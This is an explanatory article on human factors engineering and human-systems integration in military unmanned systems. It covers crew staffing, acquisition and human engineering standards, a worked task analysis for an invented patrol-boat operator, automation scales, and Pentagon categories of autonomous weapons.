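# Human factors engineering and human-systems integration in the design of military unmanned systems with graduated autonomy

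## Unmanned systems and the people who run them

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with the control station, data links, software and crew it needs to operate. The vehicle may fly, drive, float or dive. Armed forces use these systems to watch an area for longer than a pilot could stay awake, to go where a crew would risk their lives, and sometimes to carry weapons. The word "unmanned" describes only the vehicle. People plan its missions, launch it, direct it, study what its sensors collect, repair it and are accountable for what it does.

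Two fields deal with the fit between those people and the rest of the system. Human factors engineering (HFE) means designing equipment and tasks to suit what people can perceive, decide and do. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the management and engineering process that coordinates HFE with a program's other human concerns, such as how many people the system will need, what they must be able to do, how they will learn it and what might hurt them. Both apply to any military equipment, crewed or not. Unmanned systems make the work harder, partly because many of them let the crew vary how much of a task they hand over to software, and partly because the word "unmanned" can lead buyers to forget that there is a crew.

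### The crew on the ground

The most quoted crew figures are old US Air Force estimates. Keeping one Predator drone aloft for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the larger Global Hawk took 300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). An F-16, a crewed fighter, needed fewer than 100 people per mission. *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (Galdorisi, 2016) repeats the two drone figures and adds 180 for the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

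Galdorisi writes of a "crew", but the Predator and Reaper figures make more sense as the staff of a patrol than of one aircraft, because Air & Space Forces Magazine put each round-the-clock patrol at several aircraft and roughly 180 airmen. The F-16 comparison sets a full day of surveillance against a single mission, so it doesn't show which kind of aircraft takes more labor per flight hour. For the Global Hawk, an Air Force spokesman gave the magazine a lower figure of around 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts. He warned against comparing that total with the one for the smaller aircraft, because the Global Hawk collects much more material for people to analyze.

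The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) breaks down a 24-hour patrol by job. The largest group is 55 maintainers, and another 30 people make up a full-motion-video crew. Pilots are listed in two groups, of ten and four, because a small local crew handles takeoff and landing while others fly the mission from a control center. Air Combat Command's article *Piecing the puzzle together* counts more than 30 job specialties behind one patrol and rejects the idea that a pilot and a sensor operator are enough.

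The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and the newer public figures cover staff shortages rather than crews. In 2019 the service had 919 sensor operators, who work the aircraft's cameras, for 1,277 authorized posts, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). The gap had grown from 10 percent in 2016 to 28 percent because the number of posts rose while the number of operators hardly changed. The figures come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO also found too few instructors, and it judged the target for instructors too low because the Air Force had based it on a 2009 course of 49 training days. In 2011 General Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, had already told the Los Angeles Times that "our No. 1 manning problem in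 the Air Force is manning our unmanned platforms."

The people who run an unmanned system can also work very far apart. In February 2010 a Predator filmed three vehicles approaching a small unit of US soldiers in central Afghanistan. According to the same newspaper's account, which drew on the Army's investigation, a pilot, a camera operator, a mission intelligence coordinator and a safety observer were working at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In Florida, six enlisted analysts watched the same video under a civilian contractor, who condensed their observations into minute-by-minute reports and sent them to the pilot by chat. The pilot passed the information to the Army unit, and an Army captain ordered an airstrike. It killed at least 15 Afghans, and the convoy turned out to be carrying innocent men, women and children.

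The contractor had reported children, then changed the word to "adolescents". She had also reported "possible weapons" in the men's hands and, at one point, that the vehicles had turned away from the soldiers. The crew in Nevada believed that the convoy held insurgents. She had no direct line to the captain and was surprised to learn of the strike later. The case shows that the chat window, the wording of reports and the missing line to the captain are all part of the system, though a design team that considered only the aircraft and cockpit would have overlooked them. It does not prove that her caution was lost as her reports were passed on, because the investigating general found nothing in the analysts' conduct that had harmed the decision.

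In an invented example, a navy patrol ship carries four uncrewed boats that search coastal waters for small craft. All four have cameras and radar, and one also has a gun. One operator supervises them from a console aboard the ship. She assigns search areas and monitors the boats' reports instead of steering by hand, which engineers call supervisory control. She can also adjust how much of the work each boat's software does, which is called graduated autonomy. An officer can authorize use of the gun, a deck crew launches and recovers the boats, technicians repair them, and the captain is responsible for the whole operation.

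### Telling the two fields apart

HFE concerns a person and the equipment that person uses. On the invented ship, an HFE specialist would want to know whether the operator can tell a fishing skiff from an attack craft on her screen, how long that takes her, and whether an alarm from one boat hides an alarm from another. The specialist works closely with the hardware and software and produces a design.

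HSI is broader than HFE and involves more management. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration*, an official web page, describes it as both a systems engineering process and a program management effort. (The US Department of Defense adopted the name Department of War in 2025; its older documents and legal designation keep the former name.) Systems engineering makes the parts of a complicated product work as a whole, and HSI treats people as one of those parts. Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, in *Human Systems Integration*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, warn against confusing HSI with HFE. They write that the person who leads HSI needs to know systems engineering well and have a working understanding of every human domain, but need not be an expert in any of them. They add that it may be a mistake to give the job to a human factors engineer who doesn't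 know systems engineering, or to confine HSI to a specialist team with no authority over the rest of the design.

Their example of an air defense radar clarifies the division of labor. The buyer cares about the probability that the system detects a real target, which depends on both the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify what the radar picks up. An HFE specialist works on the operator's share. The HSI lead has to ensure that the program measures both shares in its models and tests, and that the design does not implicitly require operators whom the service cannot recruit or train.

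### The seven domains and the trades between them

DoD Instruction 5000.95 (2022), which covers HSI in equipment purchasing, divides the human concerns into seven domains. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment and Acquisition Workforce Resources* (Gaither, 2024) briefly defines each one. The table condenses those definitions and adds one question per domain about the invented boats.

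| Domain | What it covers | A question for the invented boats |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Applying knowledge of human abilities and limits to the design of equipment | Can the operator see at a glance which boat has the gun? |
| Manpower | The number of people and posts needed to operate, maintain, support and teach the system | Is one operator for four boats still enough at three in the morning, with one boat broken down? |
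| Personnel | The aptitudes, knowledge, skills and experience those people must have | Can any radar-qualified sailor do the job, or does it take someone rarer? |
| Training | The courses, simulators, aids and plans through which people learn the system | How does an operator practice losing contact with a boat without losing a boat? |
| Safety and occupational health | Design features that lower the risk of illness, injury or death for operators and maintainers | How does the deck crew know that the gun is safe before hoisting the boat aboard? |
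| Force protection and survivability | Features that make attack, detection and friendly fire less likely and limit the harm they do | Do the boats' radio links give away the position of the ship? |
| Habitability | The physical conditions in which people live and work, such as berthing and hygiene | Where do the extra technicians sleep on a ship that is older than the boats? |

Survivability and habitability still matter when nobody rides in the vehicle, because they apply to the crew, wherever they work. An enemy who cannot hurt a sailor on an uncrewed boat has more reason to look for the ship that controls it. A drone pilot who goes home every night still spends the shift in a windowless room, with lighting and a chair that somebody chose.

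A change in one domain tends to affect the others. Suppose the first console for the invented boats makes the operator type coordinates for every search route, and the training course takes fifteen days. A simpler console lets her draw a box on a chart, and software then plans four routes that avoid the shoals and each other, which shortens the course to ten days. With 60 new operators a year, the navy saves 300 days of student time and some instructor time, and can perhaps recruit from a wider pool of sailors. But the developer must write and test a route planner, and somebody must maintain it and keep its charts current for as long as the boats are in service.

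The simpler console probably costs less over a long service life, because the training saving recurs every year while most of the programming cost comes at the start. However, an operator who has never built a route by hand may cope badly when the planner fails, so some of the saved training days may have to go back into the course. The costs and savings may also fall to different offices, with one paying for the software now and another running cheaper courses ten years later. Unless someone compares both figures, the console that is cheaper to build is likely to seem cheaper overall.

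Such trades happen even when nobody makes them deliberately. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Air Force, short of drone pilots in 2011, started giving new ones 44 hours of cockpit training before sending them to a squadron for certification, compared with at least 200 hours for pilots of traditional warplanes. Some of that difference may reflect a different job, but the newspaper tied it to the rush to meet demand. If that is right, the service dealt with a manpower shortage by reducing training.

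### From MANPRINT to the present

Human factors became a modern discipline during the Second World War. According to Schwartz and colleagues, for decades afterwards most projects still began with the technology and left the human side to the trainers. The resulting systems were hard to use and maintain, cost a lot in manpower and training, and carried a higher risk of catastrophic loss. The US Army was among the first to respond, with a program that it named Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT) in 1986. MANPRINT made human concerns a standard part of engineering a new system from the start of its acquisition. Its seven domains differed slightly from the present ones. The Army listed system safety and health hazards separately, used the term "soldier survivability", and had no domain for habitability.

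The rest of the Pentagon, other militaries and civilian agencies adopted the approach. The British Ministry of Defence calls it Human Factors Integration, and its Defence Standard 00-251 also has seven domains. One of them, social and organizational factors, has no counterpart in the American list. The chat window and the missing line to the captain in 2010 would fit best in that domain. NATO members buy most of their equipment individually, and the alliance contributes mainly through joint research, which its Human Factors and Medicine Panel organizes.

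Human-systems integration (HSI) gained formal standing slowly in the United States. The armed services set up a joint HSI working group in 2012. In 2019 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to coordinate HSI across the department's purchasing programs, and a 2020 directive required programs to plan for it early. Instruction 5000.95 followed in April 2022. Gaither notes that it has 16 pages, while the enclosure it replaced had two. The Department of War still used the instruction's definition of HSI in May 2026.

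More policy does not guarantee better consoles. In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, a paper on human factors in ten military software programs, Ratanaphruks (2026) starts from the observation that programs carry out the policy unevenly, and she traces much of the trouble to how the Pentagon buys things.

### How a military system is bought

A purchase begins with a need, meaning a job that a force cannot do well enough. The invented navy, for example, cannot watch enough coast with the ships it has. Staff officers turn the need into requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must do, such as "detect a six-meter boat at five nautical miles in a moderate sea." For years the Pentagon approved its main requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's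 buyers, records that the Joint Force Requirements Process replaced that system on 15 January 2026.

A program office, the government team that buys the system and manages its development, then issues a request for proposals describing what the government wants. Companies submit bids, the office compares them against set criteria, and the winner signs a contract and becomes the developer. Ratanaphruks argues that if the request and the criteria leave out human factors, a company competing on price has little incentive to offer them.

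The type of contract matters too. An executive order of 30 April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default for federal purchases and requires officials to justify any other kind, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards*. Under a fixed price, the developer generally bears the cost of overruns. That should make both sides less willing to revisit a console's design after signing the contract, so it becomes more important to get the human requirements right beforehand.

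Large programs traditionally passed through three formal reviews, Milestones A, B and C, as they moved from early technology work to full development and then production. According to Ratanaphruks, programs tended to present human factors at these reviews as paperwork and had only intermittent contact with users. Since 2020 the department has offered several purchasing routes for different kinds of product, including a software route that calls for frequent releases and continuous contact with users.

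Testing overlaps with development. Developmental tests check whether the product meets its specification, while operational tests have typical users operate it under realistic conditions. The invented boats could pass every developmental test of range, speed and detection and still prove too hard for a tired sailor to operate in an operational test.

Fielding, the last step, delivers the system to the units that will use it once someone has decided it is ready. In July 2026 the US Army moved that decision to portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026). They weigh risk, upkeep, schedule and operational factors, so the same official is now responsible for both speed and readiness.

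New weapon systems take 12 years on average to reach the troops, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026. GAO partly blames weak use of user feedback for billions of dollars spent on equipment that did not consistently meet users' needs. The services began to rewrite their rules in 2025, partly to hear from users sooner, but GAO found that the plans still fell short on iterative development, in which a team builds, tests and revises in short cycles. At the average pace, a twenty-year-old who operates a new console when it arrives was eight when work on it began, so designers can only consult sailors who do a similar job today, and they have to choose those sailors with some care.

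## What human engineering standards require of a developer

Military buyers set out in standards the work a developer must do to fit a system to its crew. The main US standard is the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011), usually called MIL-STD-46855A. "Human engineering" is an older name for HFE. The standard covers process, listing the analyses, trials and tests a developer must carry out, and leaves matters such as button size to other documents. It is meant to serve for both small items and major systems, and its foreword acknowledges that this results in "a lack of detail".

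### From mission to test

Under the Department of Defense standard, the developer starts with the mission and the conditions in which the crew will carry it out, and identifies the functions the whole system must perform. For the invented patrol boats, these would include searching an area, detecting craft, identifying them, keeping off the shoals and deciding whether to fire. Analysts then work out what information and decisions each function needs, without assuming any particular hardware, software or degree of human involvement.

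That last condition is hard to meet for unmanned systems because developers often start with autonomy software that already works, and may be tempted to list what it does and leave the rest to the operator. Analysts must also estimate how quickly and accurately operators and maintainers can handle information, and include these estimates in the list of functions they produce. They must then check with the manpower, personnel and training offices that people with those abilities will be available when the system enters service.

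The developer uses those estimates to decide which functions go to people, which to the machine and which to both, a step called function allocation. The developer compares the options in trade-off studies, using known constraints and cost data, and must consider the harm to the mission if a function goes to the wrong party. The duty extends to allocations built into a product the developer reuses. Suppose the invented boats have a commercial collision-avoidance package that stops the boat whenever a sensor fails. Stopping is sensible for a survey boat, but a patrol boat would sit still in front of an unknown craft until an operator aboard the ship took over. The operator would then have a job that nobody in the program had decided to give her. Function allocation produces a set of assignments with reasons, which the buyer can order as a formal system analysis report.

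Next, the developer breaks every function that involves a person into tasks. Analysts compare the time each task takes with the time available, look for tasks that overlap, and consider the effect of long periods of duty on performance. According to a Rochester Institute of Technology library guide, a task is critical if failure to perform it as required is likely to harm cost, reliability, efficiency, effectiveness or safety. For each critical task, the standard lists 23 things to identify, from the cue that starts the task to the chance of recovering from a mistake.

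The developer must then analyze workload for each person and for the team, checking for too little work as well as too much. The results inform crew numbers, procedures and training plans, and a buyer can order a critical task analysis report. If the interface doesn't suit the people who use it, the Department of Defense standard requires the developer to change the design or restructure the task. The standard does not list extra training as a remedy at this stage, although the developer may consider personnel selection and training earlier, when allocating functions.

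During preliminary design, the human engineering staff turn these analyses into specifications, diagrams and layout drawings. They also review human engineering problems in earlier, similar systems. The staff's input matters most in small decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as whether the console gets one screen or two. This stage produces a first arrangement of equipment that meets the human performance requirements on paper.

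The developer then tests that arrangement with people, using experiments and mock-ups. The trials must involve representative users in the real environment or a realistic simulation, start as early as possible, and continue as the design matures. If necessary, the developer can revisit the function allocation in light of the results. For equipment that involves critical human performance, the Department of Defense standard requires full-scale mock-ups before anyone builds a prototype, and they must be no more elaborate than needed to answer the question being studied. A plywood hull with a dummy gun would show whether the invented deck crew can reach the safety catch while a boat swings from its hoist. The console needs a working simulation, because a static model can't show whether an operator keeps up with four boats. Computer models of the human body can predict reach and lines of sight,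 but the developer may not use them to prove compliance.

During detailed design, the developer turns the findings into drawings, screens, procedures and manuals. Human engineering staff review every drawing that affects human performance and flag designs that could cause errors. Programmers follow a style guide so that a color or word means the same thing on every screen. This stage also covers the workplace, including its noise, vibration, air and walkways.

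Testing follows a plan that the buyer has approved. Representative users perform the critical tasks in normal, emergency and degraded conditions, and the developer records how far their performance falls short of what the system needs. A human engineering reviewer must classify each failure as an equipment fault, a mismatch between equipment and user, or human error. If someone made an error in a critical task, the developer must find out why, identify any design feature that contributed substantially and propose a correction.

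### One task taken apart

The invented operator's most frequent critical task is identifying a contact, the navy's word for anything a sensor has picked up. Suppose one boat's radar detects an unknown craft five nautical miles from the patrol ship, heading for the ship at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. The captain wants to decide what to do before the craft comes within two nautical miles, which allows six minutes. The radar software needs 30 seconds to confirm that the echo is real. The boat needs another two and a half minutes to get close enough for a usable picture, and alerts the operator when it has one. The captain needs a minute to hear her report and decide, which leaves the operator two minutes to identify the contact.

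The table breaks those two minutes into steps. The times, like the boats, are invented, and a real developer would have to measure them with sailors.

| Step | Information needed | Action | Time | Likely error | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the contact | Which boat found it, where it is, how fast it is closing | Select it on the chart | 10 s | She misses it because another boat's alarm is sounding | One list of alerts for all boats, ordered by time left |
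| Get a picture | Which boat's camera can see it | Open that camera and point it | 10 s | She opens the wrong boat's camera and studies the wrong craft | Selecting the contact opens and points the right camera |
| Compare with known traffic | Transponder signals, local fishing patterns | Match position and course | 15 s | She treats a missing transponder signal as a sign of hostility | Show "no signal" without alarm colors, and note that many small craft carry no transponder |
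| Judge what it is | Shape, people, equipment, movement | Choose "fishing", "attack" or "unknown" | 35 s | She settles too early on the answer she expected | Make "unknown" as easy to choose as the other two |
| Report | Her judgment, her doubts, the time left | Send it to the captain | 20 s | The captain gets the label without the doubts | Send the picture and her stated confidence with the label |

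The steps take 90 seconds, so the operator can handle one contact with 30 seconds to spare. Two contacts that arrive together need 180 seconds, a minute more than she has. A 40-second dropout in the video link leaves too little time for even one contact, which is why the standard requires the same analysis for degraded conditions.

The design can recover some of that time. Automatic camera pointing saves 10 seconds. If the software alerts her when the radar confirms the echo rather than when the picture arrives, she can check the traffic while the boat is still on its way, which moves another 15 seconds of work out of the two minutes. A report that fills in position and time automatically might save 10 more. With all three changes, each contact needs 55 seconds after the picture arrives, and two need 110. But the earlier alert will sometimes interrupt her for contacts that turn out to be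 floating debris.

None of these changes shortens the 35 seconds she spends judging what the craft is. That step would be both the easiest and the riskiest to speed up with a software suggestion. The changes also don't help with a third contact, which would bring the total to 165 seconds. Somebody above the designer has to decide how to handle that case. The navy could post a second operator in busy waters, or pay for radar that detects the craft half a mile farther out, which would give her one more minute. It could also accept that the third contact will reach the captain as "unknown".

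The two possible mistakes in the fourth row have very different consequences. If she calls a fishing skiff an attack craft, the captain may order fire on civilians, and if she calls an attack craft a fishing skiff, the attacker gets close. The standard therefore requires the developer to assess the severity of an error and the chance of recovery as well as its probability. Keeping the camera on the craft after she reports it would give her a chance to correct either mistake.

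### Who does the work

Before this work starts, the developer normally writes a human engineering program plan, which lists the tasks, methods, milestones and amount of effort. The Department of Defense standard requires a qualified practitioner to carry out the program as a working member of the systems engineering team. It forbids a separate human engineering effort, on the ground that such efforts have proved ineffective. The *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* from HFES, the professional society for human factors, gives one idea of "qualified" when it recommends that federal agencies use people with degrees in human factors, psychology, safety or a related field.

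The rule on authority is weaker, because the practitioner only "should" have sign-off authority, "as appropriate", over the parts of the design that people interact with. A company can comply even if its practitioner attends every meeting but can't block a design decision. A buyer of an armed boat would do well to write sign-off authority into the contract, because a practitioner who can only advise is easiest to overrule when the schedule is tight.

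Other provisions make human engineering harder to ignore. It is part of the program's main reviews, from the first definition of requirements to the reviews of proposed engineering changes. The developer must keep records that link each human requirement to the design feature that meets it and the test that verifies it. If a programmer later removes the automatic camera to save bandwidth, the records required by the Department of Defense standard should show that the two-contact requirement depended on it. The prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, must pass the relevant requirements on to its suppliers and remains responsible for what they deliver.

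On the government side, DoD Instruction 5000.95 requires the program manager to plan for HSI, ensure that the program carries out task analyses and studies human error, have users try the system under operational conditions, and manage human risks for as long as the system is in service. DAU's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a guide for program staff, quotes a further requirement that the manager involve the service's own HSI staff in the working groups that write the planning documents. *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) also calls for the lead systems engineer to conduct "frequent and iterative" checks of features and usability with end users.

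Instruction 5000.95 appears to still be in force. The Department of War cited it on its HSI page in May 2026, and the DAU change log shows no revision of it between November 2024 and April 2026. Its status may have changed by December 2026, as the Pentagon is rewriting many of its purchasing rules. A program office that wants to cite it should first check the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, which gives the date of each instruction's latest change.

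### What binds a company and what only guides it

Instruction 5000.95 binds officials and affects a company only through what those officials write into the contract. Similarly, the Department of Defense intends buyers to cite MIL-STD-46855A, in whole or in part, in the statement of work, which lists the contractor's tasks. The buyer must separately list each report among the data that the contractor must deliver. A contract can therefore require a task analysis without ordering a report on it, but the developer must still keep the analysis and show it to the buyer on request.

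The buyer can leave the standard out, cite it as a guide, or make it mandatory. The difference between guidance and a requirement can depend on one verb. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Program Process and Procedure* (1999), a handbook that preceded the present standard, advised that analysts "should" quantify the parameters of each task where possible. The 2011 text uses "shall" in nearly the same sentence. A developer could treat the handbook's wording as advice, but the 2011 wording becomes an obligation once a contract invokes it.

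An appendix explains when to use the standard. The standard is generally unsuitable for contracts that cover only parts, such as transformers, or for equipment that people barely touch. If the request for proposals states performance goals that depend partly on people, such as a time limit or an error rate, the buyer should use the standard. If the request states no such goals, the buyer should consider using the standard as a guide.

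This rule has an unfortunate effect. A buyer who forgot the operator when writing the requirements is steered toward the weaker use of the standard that could have corrected the omission. "The boats shall detect a six-meter craft at five nautical miles" can pass as a requirement on the radar alone. "The operator shall identify two simultaneous contacts within two minutes" can't. The main safeguard is that the buyer must consult its own human engineering practitioners before the choice is final, which helps only if the program office has some. (A later section takes up what follows when a contract omits these standards.)

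Even a mandatory standard rarely applies in full. Tailoring means selecting the sections, paragraphs or single sentences that suit a program and its current phase, so that the buyer doesn't pay for unnecessary work. The contract for the invented boats can omit the standard's provisions on weightlessness but should keep those on vibration, because the console is on a moving ship. The contractor may propose further cuts in its bid. Some will be sensible, but a bidder confident in its data link could also propose dropping the analysis of degraded conditions, even though the two-minute budget failed first in those conditions, so the buyer should check which tasks each cut would leave unexamined.

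The standard is less useful to a buyer who chooses a finished product. If the navy bought the hypothetical boats off a commercial production line, the government itself could use the relevant provisions to analyze the tasks, judge the product's suitability and test it with users. The standard permits this work but does not require it, and the company would already have fixed most of the design.

MIL-STD-1472, one of several other documents used alongside MIL-STD-46855A, supplies design criteria for controls, displays, workspaces and the like, and it too becomes binding through a contract. Some of its clauses are easy to check, but others can hardly be checked without users. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance*, a page from the makers of a library of ready-made screen components, goes through the clauses one by one. It marks as "compliant" a clause under which the interface should minimize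 conditions that degrade human performance. A well-made button may help with that, but a developer who buys compliant components still has to test the finished screen, because its compliance depends on what the program builds with them and how busy its operators are.

SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), or SAE6906A, is broader. It covers the HSI work of contractors and subcontractors on Pentagon programs, from design to disposal, but leaves government activities to other rules. One appendix numbers each "shall" statement separately so that a buyer and a bidder can negotiate a single requirement without rewriting a paragraph. Another helps tailor the requirements to the Pentagon's different acquisition pathways. Because an industry body publishes the standard, it too binds a company only through a contract.

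Of these documents, only NATO's *Human Systems Integration Guidance for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (AEP-4685, 2022) deals specifically with unmanned systems. It is a recommendation for safe flight in airspace shared with other traffic. It sets goals that every project should meet but leaves the means open, and it calls for deeper work where human-related problems pose a greater risk. That approach would also suit uncrewed boats, but the guidance wouldn't settle how an operator identifies a target. Britain's Defence Standard 00-251, which adds a domain of social and organizational factors, takes effect through the contract, like other British defense standards.

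### Standards for crewed equipment and software that changes

The 23 items listed for a critical task reflect the equipment their writers knew. They include body movements, the space those movements require, the space available and the tools at hand, all of which still matter to a deck crew. The list also covers concurrent tasks and the limits of software, but it omits what the software is doing at a given moment and how the operator would know. A developer of unmanned systems has to add those two items.

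Graduated autonomy makes the method even harder to apply. The standard treats function allocation as a decision that the developer makes and may revise during development, but the operator in the hypothetical example can change it several times in a watch. If each of the four boats has three autonomy settings, there are 81 combinations. No developer will analyze them all, so someone has to choose the common or dangerous ones and record the reasons.

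The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855* partly covers changes after delivery. Its guidance on tailoring requires developers to apply the standard throughout the life of an evolving system and to update that application at each new phase or contract. For older systems, the standard generally covers new interfaces and any old ones they affect, and exempts components that stay in place unaffected. It should also apply if the way people use the equipment changes at all. Because exceptions are possible, the guidance describes an evaluation by a practitioner as "extremely advisable" but does not require one.

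With software changes, it is hard to judge what is "unaffected". Suppose an update to the invented boats' radar software cuts false alarms from twelve an hour to two. The ten seconds allowed for noticing a contact came from trials with frequent alarms, and may be too short for an operator who has been watching a quiet screen for hours. The update is probably an improvement, but it has made part of the task analysis out of date, even though the console looks the same and the developer could argue in good faith that its use hasn't changed.

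Frequent software releases are the other difficulty. Requiring an analysis for "each phase or contract" made sense when a new version took years, but a team that releases software every two weeks has no phase to which it can attach a new analysis. Policy is pushing toward faster releases. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (Vance, 2026) describes it as a department-wide policy to speed up, secure and manage such software. Automated tests can check the code in each new version within minutes, but testing how a tired sailor reads the screen requires a sailor.

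The standard suits software fairly well except in its timing, which is a poor fit. A contract can fix much of this problem by listing the changes that reopen the task analysis, whatever the release schedule. For the hypothetical boats, the list might include any change to what the software decides alone, when it alerts the operator, or what a boat does after losing contact. A practitioner would revisit the affected rows of the table, and a few operators would try the new version before it reached the ships. Most releases would affect no rows and need only a short check.

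The arrangement costs money, because someone with the right skills has to stay on the contract after delivery. It can also miss a change in the job that builds up over twenty small updates, each below the threshold. The contract should therefore require a full comparison with the last analyzed version at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year.

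## Graduated autonomy: who does what, and who can change it

Graduated autonomy lets people set the machine's share of each function to one of several levels, depending on the situation. A mode is one combination of these settings, and it determines who performs each function. In the hypothetical patrol boat example, the operator might steer one boat by hand through a crowded harbor mouth, let the other three follow software-planned routes, and identify every contact herself.

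### Automation, remote control and full autonomy

Automation means using a machine to do something that a person does or could do. A bilge pump that starts when the water rises is automated, but its autonomy isn't graduated, because the crew can only switch it on or off. According to Galdorisi, the Pentagon's Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap distinguished automatic systems, which follow preprogrammed directions, from autonomous ones, which direct themselves toward a goal. By that definition, a boat that holds a compass course is automatic and a boat that works out its own way around a shoal is autonomous. The distinction is less clear than it seems, since the route planner also follows instructions that a programmer wrote.

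Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a data link. Jeffrey Caton, in a 2015 survey for the U.S. Army War College, cites a Pentagon rule that an aircraft cannot be both remotely controlled and autonomous at the same time. He notes that the rule doesn't fit cases where an operator steers the camera while an autopilot flies the aircraft. Caton treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator, which can differ between subsystems and change during a mission. That view suits graduated autonomy, because a boat's autonomy changes when the operator takes over steering, even though its hull and computer stay the same.

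Full autonomy is harder to define. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen compares several definitions, including a strict one by the human factors researcher David Kaber, which requires an autonomous agent to sustain itself in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Kaber considers a machine that can't set its own goals automated, however capable it is. He concludes that autonomy has no levels and that "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer.

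Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept a weapon that governed itself, because they could not predict what it would do. He argues that existing systems have only "bounded autonomy", in which people decide what the machine should do and set its limits. In the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, Williams and Scharre likewise treat autonomy as a capability that exists within organizations, policies and human control. On this view, even the highest mode of a graduated system uses autonomy that people have delegated and should be able to withdraw.

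### Scales for dividing the work

The best-known scale has ten levels of automation and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on undersea vehicles controlled from the surface. The table follows a shorter wording that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000, and applies it to one decision in the invented example: which area a boat should search next.

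| Level | How the boat gets its next search area |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator chooses without help |
| 2 | The software lists all the options, and she chooses |
| 3 | The software narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The software recommends one |
| 5 | The software sends the boat there if she approves |
| 6 | The software sends the boat there unless she vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The software sends the boat and always informs her |
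| 8 | The software sends the boat and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | The software sends the boat and informs her only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | The software settles everything and ignores her |

The steps between levels are unequal. From level 2 to level 4 the operator gets more help but still makes the choice. At level 5 the boat waits if she does nothing, but at level 6 it goes. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

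The scale also focuses on choosing and acting, and leaves out who gathers and who interprets the information. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

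Suppose two versions of the boats' console both require the operator's approval before a boat closes in on a contact. One shows her plain video, and the other adds the label "probable attack craft". Both are at level 5 for the decision, but the labeled version automates much more of the analysis, so her approval depends partly on a judgment she didn't make. A buyer who specified only "operator approval required" could receive either console. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level for each stage mainly by its likely effect on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

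The Pentagon's roadmap used a coarser scale of four levels for the whole system:

- **Human operated:** a person makes all the decisions, although the vehicle may report what its sensors detect.
- **Human delegated:** the vehicle performs particular functions, such as engine control, after a person switches them on.
- **Human supervised:** the vehicle performs a wide range of activities under general direction, and can start some itself if they fall within its current task.
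- **Fully autonomous:** people set goals, and the system turns them into tasks and carries them out.

Even at the roadmap's top level, a person can change the goals or step in during an emergency, though perhaps after a delay. That differs from level 10 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the computer ignores the person, and from Kaber's definition, in which the machine sets the goals. A bidder who offers a "fully autonomous" boat could mean any of the three, and the buyer should ask which.

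### The Pentagon's three weapon categories

For weapons, the Pentagon has a separate set of categories in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The categories depend on who selects the target. The directive defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them and guide the weapon to the one the operator chose. In the 2023 wording that Schraagen quotes, an autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. Schraagen stresses that being able to override a weapon does not make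 it semi-autonomous.

The categories depend little on how advanced a weapon is. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, date from the 1970s and use no artificial intelligence. Once a crew activates them, they search for, track and shoot at anything that matches preset limits on speed and angle of approach, which could include a friendly aircraft. They are autonomous weapons under the directive, but Kaber's test would exclude them because they set no goals. A boat could use far more advanced software and still be semi-autonomous, as long as a person picked every target.

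Many people use "the loop" as shorthand for these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop". Someone in the loop must act before the weapon can engage a target, while someone on the loop watches and can stop it.

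A supervisor "on the loop" can have more control after launch than an operator "in the loop", although the phrases suggest that control weakens steadily from "in" to "out". A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. The supervisor of an autonomous gun may be able to stop it halfway through an engagement. Being in the loop guarantees a human choice at the start, but the amount of control after that depends on the design.

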